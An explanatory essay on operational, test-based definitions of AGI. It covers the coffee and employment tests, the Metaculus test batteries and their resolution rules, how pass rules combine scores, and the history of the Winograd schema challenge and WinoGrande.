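# Defining artificial general intelligence by tests: language, conversation, prediction and transfer

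## What it means to define AGI by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, instead of excelling at one job such as chess or route planning. Researchers have never agreed on what would count as AGI. Some have tried to settle the question with tests, counting a system as an AGI if, for example, it passes certain exams, performs well enough in a certain kind of conversation, or learns a new game as quickly as a person does.

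The ambition to build artificial general intelligence is as old as the computer, but the term is fairly recent. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. He cared whether a machine could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, not whether it was conscious.

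AI researchers got the phrase separately. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the date as 2001. Goertzel had doubts about the name even as he spread it, because no real system will ever be totally general. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to specify how much generality is enough.

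### Words and procedures

*AGI*, a short briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical system that does at least as well as humans on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Two people who accept this definition can still disagree about whether a particular system qualifies, because the wording leaves open which tasks count, how many make a vast majority, and which humans set the level.

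An operational definition closes those gaps by giving a procedure and a result to be reached. For example, "the thermometer reads above 38°C" is an operational definition of fever, while "the patient is hot and unwell" is not. Doctors can argue about whether 38°C is the right threshold, but they will rarely argue about whether a patient's temperature is above it.

Test-based definitions of AGI share a few terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. A test battery is a set of different tests whose results count together. A raw score means little by itself, so testers also need a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. A score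 that passes against that baseline can fail against one set by specialists. A pass rule states which results count as success, such as passing all four tests or eight out of ten. Most current candidates for AGI are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage and can therefore answer questions, write code and hold a conversation.

### What a pass can establish

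People who propose a test for AGI don't always say which of three claims they are making. They may mean that passing is necessary, so a system that fails is not an AGI. They may mean that passing is sufficient, so any system that passes is an AGI. Or they may mean only that passing is evidence, which should raise our confidence that the system is an AGI.

These claims can be compared using two probabilities, the chance that a generally intelligent system would pass, P(pass | general), and the chance that a system without general intelligence would pass, P(pass | not general). If the test is necessary, P(pass | general) is 1. If it is sufficient, P(pass | not general) is 0. The ratio of the first probability to the second measures how strongly a pass supports the claim that a system is general. Suppose general systems would pass nine times in ten and other systems three times in ten. Then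 a pass multiplies the odds that the system is general by three. If engineers later build narrow programs that also pass nine times in ten, the ratio drops to one and a pass is no longer evidence that a system is general.

Something like this happened with chess. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects some of the old predictions. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", though they cautioned that there might be a trick to chess as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could do nothing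 else. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that moving its skill to any other problem would have taken substantial human reprogramming. The probability that a program without general intelligence would pass the test, P(pass | not general), had looked tiny mainly because nobody had yet built such a program.

Exams written for people carry the same risk. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observes that their designers assume a test taker who shares the basic features of human intelligence. IQ tests include verbal analogies, for example, because people who do well on them tend to be good at many other things. Goertzel remarked in 2011 that the narrow programs that solved such analogies reasonably well had no other useful abilities.

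### Coffee, college and jobs

The best-known single-task proposals are more ambitious than chess. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in a 2007 interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a test protocol. The robot starts at the front door of a home whose owner has no connection with its builders and no special knowledge of AI. It has to knock, explain itself, go in when invited, find the kitchen, work out how to use the equipment, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues think a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice.

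The coffee test is a poor necessary condition for general intelligence, because a person paralysed from the neck down would fail it and nobody would conclude that she lacked intelligence. A system with no body would fail for an equally uninformative reason. Whether passing is sufficient is harder to say. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, think the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat", because kitchens vary so much that the only economical approach is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. Yet a year earlier, *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) had listed the same test among tasks that some researchers expect a narrow system to be able to game. A robot that can learn any chore might also still be very bad at contract law. Passing therefore seems to be good evidence of everyday physical competence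 but weaker evidence of other abilities.

Goertzel's own suggestion was the robot college student, in which a robot enrols in a human university, takes classes in the same way as humans, and gets its degree. This tests a much wider range of abilities than the coffee test, since a degree takes years of varied work, set by teachers who did not have the robot in mind. But many adults could not finish a degree, including a good part of the secondary-educated sample that Burnell and colleagues would use as a baseline, and we do not usually deny them general intelligence. The proposal is also vague. Universities and subjects differ enormously in difficulty, and the result depends heavily on how strictly one reads "in the same way as humans". A language model that handed in all the written work for an online course would pass only on a loose reading.

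Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, went further with the employment test of 2005. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his wording. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction they perform acceptably is a measure of progress. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides (Nilsson, 2008), gives a sample of the jobs he had in mind, drawn from a list of more than 1,500. They include dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. Programs would need only the ability to do these jobs, not to be employed in them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

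MIRI favoured this definition and suggested testing it by choosing a list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. MIRI concedes that probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. It replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train much faster. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the standard of comparison from one person to the whole workforce.

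Nilsson wrote that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. This is plausible if it means that the system could learn to do them, since a new AGI, like a school leaver, might not yet know any of the jobs. But the ability to do those tasks is not sufficient for human-level AI. Fifteen hundred separate programs, one for each occupation, could automate all that work without any of them being general. Nilsson clearly saw this, because he argued in the same article against special-purpose systems and for educable ones that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

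### Why one task gave way to many

The weakness of any single-task test is that somebody can build a machine for that task alone. The MIRI piece gives self-driving cars as another example, after chess. An AI scientist of the 1960s might well have thought AGI had arrived on seeing a car drive itself through traffic. Google achieved this with what the piece calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in high precision beforehand. It is also hard to know in advance which tasks have a shortcut. Goertzel and Wigmore found that for almost any practical test, some researchers thought it captured the heart of the AGI problem while others thought narrow methods could easily pass it. They saw no way to find out who was right except to have a lot of people try very hard for a long time.

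Goertzel and Wigmore also conjectured that single tests may be a poor measure of partial progress toward AGI. Suppose human-level intelligence needs ten components that work closely together. A system with six of them might be bad at nearly everything, and a much simpler program built for one task would beat it on that task. A researcher more than halfway to AGI would then keep losing to people who are nowhere near it. Russell Wallace, in a mailing-list exchange that Goertzel posted beneath the essay, made a simpler point that also applies to finished systems. Even if a system aces a test, you still don't know how many other things it can do. He concluded that the only somewhat reliable measure is a compound test made of many different tasks.

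A battery of tests is harder to game than a single test, but builders could still write a narrow program for each task and add a dispatcher that picks the right one. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement". Some batteries rule it out with a unified-system clause, which requires one integrated system to pass every test. Adams and colleagues preferred to make it impractical. They recommended a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in a setting that the builders cannot know beforehand, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook instead of a named one, and they wanted systems that could take on new tasks without reprogramming. Burnell and colleagues similarly ask for private test questions, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data.

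Using more tests also requires more decisions about how to combine their scores. Goertzel noted in the same exchange that different weightings of the tests will rank different systems first. Whether a system passes can therefore depend on the pass rule, even when everyone agrees on the scores.

### Who needs to check, and the economic alternative

Researchers often do good work without precisely defining their goal, as engineers did with self-driving cars. But anyone forecasting or betting on the date of AGI needs an event that will visibly happen or not. The forecasting site Metaculus has published questions that specify batteries of tests for this purpose.

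Claims by AI companies have made an agreed definition more urgent. In September 2026, George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported that OpenAI was saying AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser noted that AI systems reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lack essential faculties by others. Outsiders cannot check a claim like OpenAI's until the definition is settled, and even then they need access. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results.

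OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sounds close to Nilsson's employment test, but it includes no list of jobs, no measure of outperforming and no judge. What qualifies can also change, because work that machines do cheaply tends to fall in price and so to count as less economically valuable.

Other economic definitions are much easier to check. METR mentions $100 billion in profits, citing a press report about Microsoft and OpenAI, and 10% growth in world GDP. An accountant could verify the profits, but they measure a business's success rather than a system's generality. A narrow product with no competitors might earn that much, while a general system would earn nothing if its makers gave it away. Growth depends on regulation and on how quickly firms adopt new tools, as well as on what the tools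 can do. A test excludes these factors and measures the system alone, though only on the tasks its designers thought to include.

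## Test batteries written for forecasts and bets

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. Every question on the site needs resolution criteria, the conditions that settle the answer. In January 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus and posts there as Anthony, wrote the criteria for a question about AGI. His original wording still appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. Aguirre noted that AGI is hard to define precisely, so he wanted a definition more closely tied to established benchmarks. He chose four tests that one software system must pass, and he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete them all.

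Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, later wrote a harder battery for the same site. It also has four tests, but Barnett claimed only that at least some humans could complete them. People often quote the dates from these two questions in arguments about AI, usually without mentioning the detailed conditions attached to them.

### The four tests of 2020

Aguirre did not explain his choices one by one, though the wording makes most of the purposes fairly clear.

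The system has to "reliably" pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Aguirre asked for the text-only type of test used for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. Judges can bring up any subject, so this is the only one of the four tests whose content the builders cannot know in advance.

The system also has to score at least 90% on Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and working out what it refers to is supposed to require everyday knowledge. There are usually two candidates, so guessing gets about half right. Aguirre asked for a "robust" version, such as the Winogrande dataset, on which people score 90% or more. He presumably wanted to catch programs that pick the right answer from word associations without understanding the situation.

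The system has to reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an exam that many American students take for university admission. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system must work from images of the exam pages, which excludes a program that handles typed text but cannot read a graph. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. This limit guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a system's training data. Aguirre allowed training on any other mathematics problems, as long as they were arguably distinct from SAT exams.

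The remaining test requires the system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game, from the screen image and the standard controls. It must explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, or about 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. The game gives rewards rarely, and only after long sequences of correct moves, so a program that tries random moves and repeats whatever scores can play for a very long time without scoring. The limit on playing time stops developers from making up for slow learning with more practice. One early forecaster thought the question would be far from AGI without this test.

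The SAT condition has proved hard to apply because developers train language models on text from all over the web, where exams from 2015 to 2020 are easy to find, and rarely publish a full list of what they used. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one user betting on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that nobody will exclude SAT questions from a training run just to satisfy Metaculus. A model could therefore be far better at school mathematics than the 75th percentile and still fail the condition because of its training data, and outsiders would have no way to check what that data included.

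The game test has a gap in the other direction, because Aguirre limited practice on *Montezuma's Revenge* but not on games like it. A builder could train a system on hundreds of similar games and then give it 99 hours on this one. That would make the 100-hour limit much less demanding than it looks, though it isn't obviously cheating, since people also come to a new game with experience of old ones.

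The claim that a typical college-educated person could easily do all this is also slightly overstated. Three-quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile. People who finish college do better than the average SAT taker, but many would not find a 600 in mathematics easy.

### A model Ferrari and an exam in 57 subjects

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a betting market copied from Barnett's question, uses an older version of his criteria. His Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The test is adversarial, so the judges ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and try to expose the machine. A program can get through a few minutes of small talk by being vague or changing the subject, but that is much harder during two hours of difficult questions.

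Barnett, like Aguirre, wrote that the system must pass "reliably", but then added that a single demonstration is enough, which is a much weaker standard. A system that fools the judges one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If its developers can keep trying and publish the success, a system that usually fails can pass under the single-demonstration rule.

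Barnett's second test requires general robotic capabilities. Given readable instructions and suitable robotic hardware, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, without help. This tests whether the system can turn written instructions into a long series of precise movements and notice when a part is in the wrong place. Like Wozniak's coffee test, it involves the physical world, which none of Aguirre's tests do. Unlike a stranger's kitchen, though, the Ferrari kit has a known set of parts and a published assembly guide, so a team could rehearse with it for years. A single successful assembly is therefore only weak evidence of the general capabilities Barnett wanted to test.

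The third test is a set of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, now usually called MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The older wording requires at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. The 75% floor excludes a system that has a high average but does badly in one subject, such as law. The floor was later dropped, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the criteria as they stood on 26 February 2026, lists only the 90% average.

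That small edit changes what counts as a pass. A system that scores 92% in 56 subjects and zero in the last one averages just over 90%, so it passes under the new rule and fails under the old one. This is called compensatory scoring, because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. It suits some purposes well, but it is an odd fit for a definition of generality, which should detect gaps in a system's abilities.

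Barnett's last test is programming. The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one submission per problem. Counting the best of many submissions would make the test much easier. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Allowing only one submission is also closer to a real job interview, where a candidate can't submit ten programs and have only the best one counted.

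Barnett's question set is so broad that probably no single person could pass all of his tests. His phrase "at least some humans" is probably true of each test separately, with different humans passing each one. MIRI had the same difficulty with its vocational exams, and in both cases the standard has shifted from one person to a group.

Barnett later called this definition out of date and recommended a newer question of his, which depends entirely on one long Turing test with experts as both the judges and the human participants.

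### One system, or four programs in a box

Both batteries include a unified-system clause, in almost the same words. The system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car. Aguirre and Barnett both want the clause to require "a single system applicable to many problems" rather than a collection of specialised sub-systems, the "big switch statement" that worried Adams and colleagues. Both say that they do not mean it as an extra test of introspection.

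People have argued at length on an internet forum about whether this works. A critic of the Metaculus questions wrote that, apart from the Turing test, Aguirre's tests are simple, narrow tasks, and that passing them doesn't indicate that a system would be good at anything else. He argued that the first system to pass probably won't be an AGI, because it is much easier to train a model for a few known tasks than to build one, and that a company might even do so for the publicity. He made the same complaint about Barnett's battery.

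His opponent replied that the unified-system clause is essential. The tests differ greatly, and one system has to pass them all without having been pieced together for that purpose. Such a system would have to be general enough to do many other things.

The critic then returned to the wording, which does not restrict how developers train the system, apart from the limit on SAT exams. He said developers could fine-tune (further train) an existing language model such as GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be a single neural network with no separate Montezuma part, because the same numerical weights would handle every task. It could also explain its answers and describe the game as it played. Yet the extra training would not make it good at unrelated tasks, and might well make it worse at them. The opponent conceded that this seemed possible already,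 but pointed out that nobody had done it.

The critic is right about the text, because a ban on separate sub-systems is a rule about architecture and his objection is about training. In 2020 the ban may have seemed to cover both. Few programs could both read and play Atari games, so joining these skills in one system would have been an achievement in itself. Language models made it much easier to put many skills into one network, which raised the chance that a system without general intelligence would pass. The phrase "applicable to many problems" does express the requirement that the opponent had in mind, but neither question includes a way to check it.

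The unification clause can also admit the kind of assembled system it was supposed to exclude. A language model can call a separate game-playing program, read its log and describe the progress in fluent English, which meets the examples in the clause. One bettor in the Manifold market called the unification requirement "somewhat subjective", and this example shows why.

Still, the opponent has a point about the systems people actually build. If a company trains a model as an all-purpose assistant, without Metaculus in mind, and it passes all four tests, that is much better evidence of generality than the same scores from a model fine-tuned for the tests. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how the model was trained, which can't be determined from the scores. One remedy would be to add a few tasks that are kept secret until developers have finished training. A system trained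 only on the four public tests would probably fail the new tasks.

Another Manifold user raised the same worry in a market titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It will resolve "yes" if the system that settles Barnett's question is so limited that the market's creator would find it absurd to call it AGI. His rough standard is whether anything fundamental prevents the system from, say, running a company or developing new medicines. The market stood at 76%, but only seven people had traded in it and the answer depends on one person's judgment, so it is evidence that the worry is common but not much more.

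### Who decides, and on what evidence

Aguirre's question resolves when somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when developers make a "confident credible statement" that their existing system can meet them. If people dispute the result, Aguirre and two AI experts, whom he has promised to choose in good faith, settle it by majority vote. The resolution date is the day a talk, paper, press release or other public report first describes the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes months later.

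Barnett's question can be resolved in three ways, and whichever happens first counts. Two are the same as before, a demonstration and a developer's statement. The third is a vote by a committee of Barnett and two experts he picks, which can resolve the question itself rather than only hear disputes. The site's administrators also judge whether a Turing test was well designed.

A credible statement from the developer can resolve the question even if nobody has run all four tests. A company could say, for example, that its model would pass a Loebner-style Turing test. Turing tests with proper judges cost money and take time to arrange, and nobody is obliged to hold one, so without this rule the question might stay open for years after a capable system appeared.

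But the people with the best information also have the strongest motive to exaggerate. The rule is nearly the opposite of the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues want. The word "credible" and the chance to dispute a claim provide some protection. A general announcement would not be enough. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, but it was using its own idea of AGI. For Aguirre's question, it would have to state that its model meets his criteria, including the one about fewer than ten SAT exams.

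Other bettors have tried to do without detailed criteria. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 took its name from Aguirre's question, but its creator decided to rely on his own opinion and that of a majority of industry experts. Participants soon asked what would happen if nobody ran the Turing test, or if experts called a system weak AGI although it had never solved *Montezuma's Revenge*. The creator admitted that expert consensus was a vague measure. He also said that he expected a system to deserve the name by then but was betting against it, because he doubted that the experts would agree. Forecasters therefore had to predict the opinions of experts as well as the abilities of machines, a kind of problem that operational definitions are supposed to remove.

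### From "artificial general intelligence" to "weakly general AI"

Aguirre's question originally asked about the first "Artificial General Intelligence system". Its title is now *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). It is unclear exactly when the title changed, but it had done so by January 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation, reposted the question under that title (Lifeboat Foundation, 2023).

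The edit changed the question's text as well as its title. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy with the original date but the revised text, defines "AI system" where the first version defined "an artificial general intelligence". It also omits a paragraph in which Aguirre had discussed the difficulty of defining AGI. The four tests did not change, so scores that would have qualified a system as an AGI under the old text would qualify it only as weakly general under the new one.

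The revised text does not explain the change, but one likely reason is that readers complained that the criteria fell well short of what most people mean by AGI. Aguirre had conceded from the start that his criteria set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another AGI question on the site. Once Barnett's harder question existed, the site also needed a way to tell the two apart. Barnett's question went through a similar change. Its address still includes the words "date of artificial general intelligence", but its title now refers to the first "general AI system".

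The rename was an improvement, because the old title encouraged people to treat a forecast about four particular tests as a forecast about AGI. But "weakly general" still implies some generality, so the new title doesn't settle the dispute about whether the tests show any.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

In the summer of 2026, the Metaculus community's median date for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of its probability ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For Barnett's general AI system, the median was 8 November 2030 and the middle half ran from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. Both questions were still open, and about 1,800 people had forecast on the first and 1,900 on the second.

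These figures change a lot over time. A Metaculus list dated 26 July 2026 has later medians, 23 August 2028 and October 2032. In February, according to Longterm Wiki, the median for the general system was April 2033. When the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, the Metaculus median for Aguirre's question was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution, and later that month the median had moved to 17 October 2027.

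A system has to pass all four tests, so each date is a forecast for the test that takes longest. If a model could already do everything on Barnett's list except build the Ferrari, the median would be a forecast about robotics. On Aguirre's question, the slowest condition might have little to do with ability, such as a developer's willingness to leave SAT exams out of its training data. Forecasters also have to estimate whether anyone will run the tests or make a statement that the judges accept.

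All this assumes that forecasters read the criteria. Nobody knows how many do, and some probably enter the date when they expect AGI in their own sense of the word, in which case the median mixes answers to different questions. The Manifold copy of Barnett's question gave an expected date of about 2036, several years after the Metaculus median. Part of that gap is probably due to the expected date being a mean, since a small chance of a very late arrival makes a mean later by much more than a median.

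### Graduate students and ten tasks

The other AGI question that Aguirre mentioned is *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), which he wrote in December 2016. Its test is an imagined exam rather than a list of benchmarks. A machine competes with three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Over two hours, three expert interviewers put the same questions to all four. The interviewers choose the questions and design them to favour the humans. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult another person.

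This avoids some weaknesses of the fixed batteries. Builders can't train a system for the exam, because the questions don't exist until the interviewers write them, and interviewers can target whatever machines are known to be bad at. Internet access reduces the advantage of a system that has memorised more facts. But the exam consists entirely of questions and answers, so a machine that passed might be unable to play a simple video game or assemble a model car. The human baseline is also much higher than the level of a typical college graduate. Most people would fail the exam, so passing it is a poor necessary condition for general intelligence.

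By November 2025, about 2,800 forecasters had given a 96% chance of parity before 2040. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* used the same exam with an earlier deadline, and its traders put the chance at 74%.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks. Some are things that many people can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game. Others are professional work, such as writing legal briefs without inventing any cases. Three require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Eight successes out of ten count as strong evidence of general intelligence, but not proof.

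A system must complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks to reach the threshold of eight, because the rule allows only two failures. Almost no human could complete even one. If the threshold were seven, a system could fail all three and still pass by completing the more ordinary tasks.

### All of them, or most of them

The Metaculus batteries require a system to pass every test, while Marcus and Brundage require eight of ten, a k-of-n rule. The two rules can give very different results for the same system. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each test, and passing one doesn't change its chance of passing another, its chance of passing all four tests is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.

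The chance of passing at least eight of ten tests is the sum of the chances of passing exactly eight, nine and ten. There are 45 ways to choose which two tests the system fails, so the chance of exactly eight passes is 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 19.4%. The chance of exactly nine is 38.7%, and the chance of all ten is 34.9%, for a total of 93%. The same calculation for weaker systems gives the following results.

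| Chance of passing each test | All four | At least eight of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 38% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 93% | 35% |

A strong system is much more likely to pass under the eight-of-ten rule than under the all-four rule, and a weak one is slightly less likely to. Suppose, for illustration, that general systems pass each test 90% of the time and narrow ones 50% of the time. Passing all four tests then multiplies the odds that a system is general by about 10, and passing eight of ten multiplies them by 17. Passing all ten multiplies them by more than 350, but about two-thirds of general systems would fail. A strict rule gives better evidence when a system passes, but it also fails many systems that should have passed.

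Barnett's question set used to require a system to score at least 75% in every one of the 57 subjects in a single test. A system with an independent 99% chance of reaching 75% in each subject would pass all 57 only 56% of the time.

Real test results are unlikely to be independent. A system that reads badly will do badly on every test that involves reading, so its failures will tend to coincide. If a system passes each of four tests 90% of the time, its chance of passing all four ranges from 60%, when failures never coincide, to 90%, when they always do. The 66% in the example is near the bottom of that range, and the true figure should be higher because the tests draw on related skills.

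The k-of-n rule looks less attractive when failures are correlated. The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance and could affect any test, but a system may fail the same two tests every time because it lacks an ability that both require. If only two tests in a battery of ten involve a video game or a physical object, a system that can only read and write could still pass eight. It would fail under Aguirre's rule because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and under Barnett's because of the Ferrari.

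## Written tests of language and knowledge

Four of the eight tests in the two Metaculus batteries are written tests that a computer can mark: Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics in Aguirre's, and MMLU and the APPS programming problems in Barnett's. They cost little to run, so researchers have tried far more systems on them than on long Turing tests or model Ferraris. AI systems have reached the required score on at least three of the four, but people still disagree about what those scores mean. The Winograd schemas show why most clearly, because two of the test's designers later co-wrote an account of how it failed.

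### A trophy and a suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted to replace the Turing test because he thought free conversation made it too easy for a program to pass by using jokes and evasive answers. The best-known example in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The word "it" obviously refers to the trophy, but refers to the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small".

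The swap blocks many shortcuts. A program that always picks the first thing the sentence mentions will be right when the word is "big" and wrong when it is "small". The test includes only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so this program will get about half the questions right, no better than guessing. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue that stays the same when the special word changes.

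The special word itself can also provide a clue. Levesque and colleagues rejected a pair of sentences in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since a program need only know which word goes with women and which with pills. They also rejected an example in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" is going fast, since writers so often mention racecars and speed together. But a trophy and a suitcase can each be big or small, so to choose between them, a reader seems to need to know that a thing won't fit when it is too large or its container is too small. Levesque and colleagues called such sentences "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would solve them.

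People find the answers obvious, so the pass mark was close to 100%. A program that reached it would, with very high probability, be doing something "we would say shows thinking in people". Levesque and colleagues expected success to come from programs with explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and so on, but they were willing to accept programs that used statistics from large collections of text if those worked better.

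### From guessing to 90%

For several years, no program did well on Winograd schemas. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. In 2018 a rule-based program that searched the web for evidence scored 57.1% on a standard set of 273 schemas, and was the first to beat guessing on the whole set.

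Language models then overtook the hand-built programs. The simplest method replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and picks the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability. "The trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too big" should get a higher probability than the version in which the suitcase is too big. Nobody has to program in any facts about containers. This method scored 63.7% in 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5% by fine-tuning a model on other pronoun sentences, and that November another team reached 90.1%. Human scores on these schemas mostly fall between 92% and 97%.

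The 90.1% came from a model that had trained on WinoGrande, the larger dataset that Aguirre names in his criteria. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were getting the right answers for the wrong reasons, and tried to build a version without clues that gave away the answers. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, each including a word from a randomly assigned how-to article so that the topics would vary. This produced about 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each question, and the team kept it only if most of them chose the intended answer, they found one option clearly more plausible, and the words around the pronoun didn't give the answer away by association. About 53,000 questions remained.

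People who check questions one at a time can miss some patterns, so the team also wrote a filter called AFLite. They fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions, then used it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers representing its content. AFLite trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these lists, and had each one predict the answers to the questions it had not been trained on. If at least three-quarters of the predictions for a question were right, the question probably contained some crude pattern. AFLite deleted the 500 most predictable questions and repeated the process until fewer than 500 met that threshold.

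For example, the filter removed a pair of sentences saying that William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak (in one sentence) or very strong (in the other). A program can work out who "he" is by matching the negative word to the less impressive climber and the positive word to the other, without knowing anything about climbing. After filtering, 12,282 questions remained.

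The human baseline of 94.0% is the accuracy of a majority vote of three workers on each question. If each worker is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is about 94% when p is 85%. Mistakes probably cluster on the more confusing sentences, so a typical worker's own score may be between 85% and 94%.

RoBERTa, the best model in 2019, scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, but only 58.6% after training on 640. By 2021 the gap to human performance had closed, and a fine-tuned system called UNICORN had reached 91.2%, above Aguirre's threshold of 90%. *WinoWhat* (2025) gives GPT-4's score as 87.5%, after only a few examples and no special training. That is slightly below the threshold, but it may be about what one attentive person would score.

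### What the authors concluded

Kocijan's co-authors included Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to design the original test. They judged that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but lacked construct validity, meaning that it did not measure common sense as it was supposed to. Their main explanation was that they had confused a task with a method. People use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, so the designers assumed that a machine would have to do the same.

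The questions were part of the problem. Researchers found that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 standard schemas, such as one about whether a tree or a roof needs repairing. But a program that got those 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would average about 57%, so these associations alone can't explain much of the 90%. WinoGrande has worse flaws, despite the filtering. Kocijan and colleagues cite a question that describes covering round tables with square tablecloths and then asks which of the two was square. They also found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin. The original design guaranteed against clues unrelated to the special word by choosing one sentence from each pair at random. In WinoGrande, the choice often depended on the filter, so that guarantee no longer strictly holds.

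Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and others, who corrected for lenient scoring, leftover patterns and overlap with training data. Existing models then scored significantly lower, but the experiments covered only fine-tuned systems. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the standard schemas in 2020 without fine-tuning for the task, so fine-tuning can't fully explain the high scores either.

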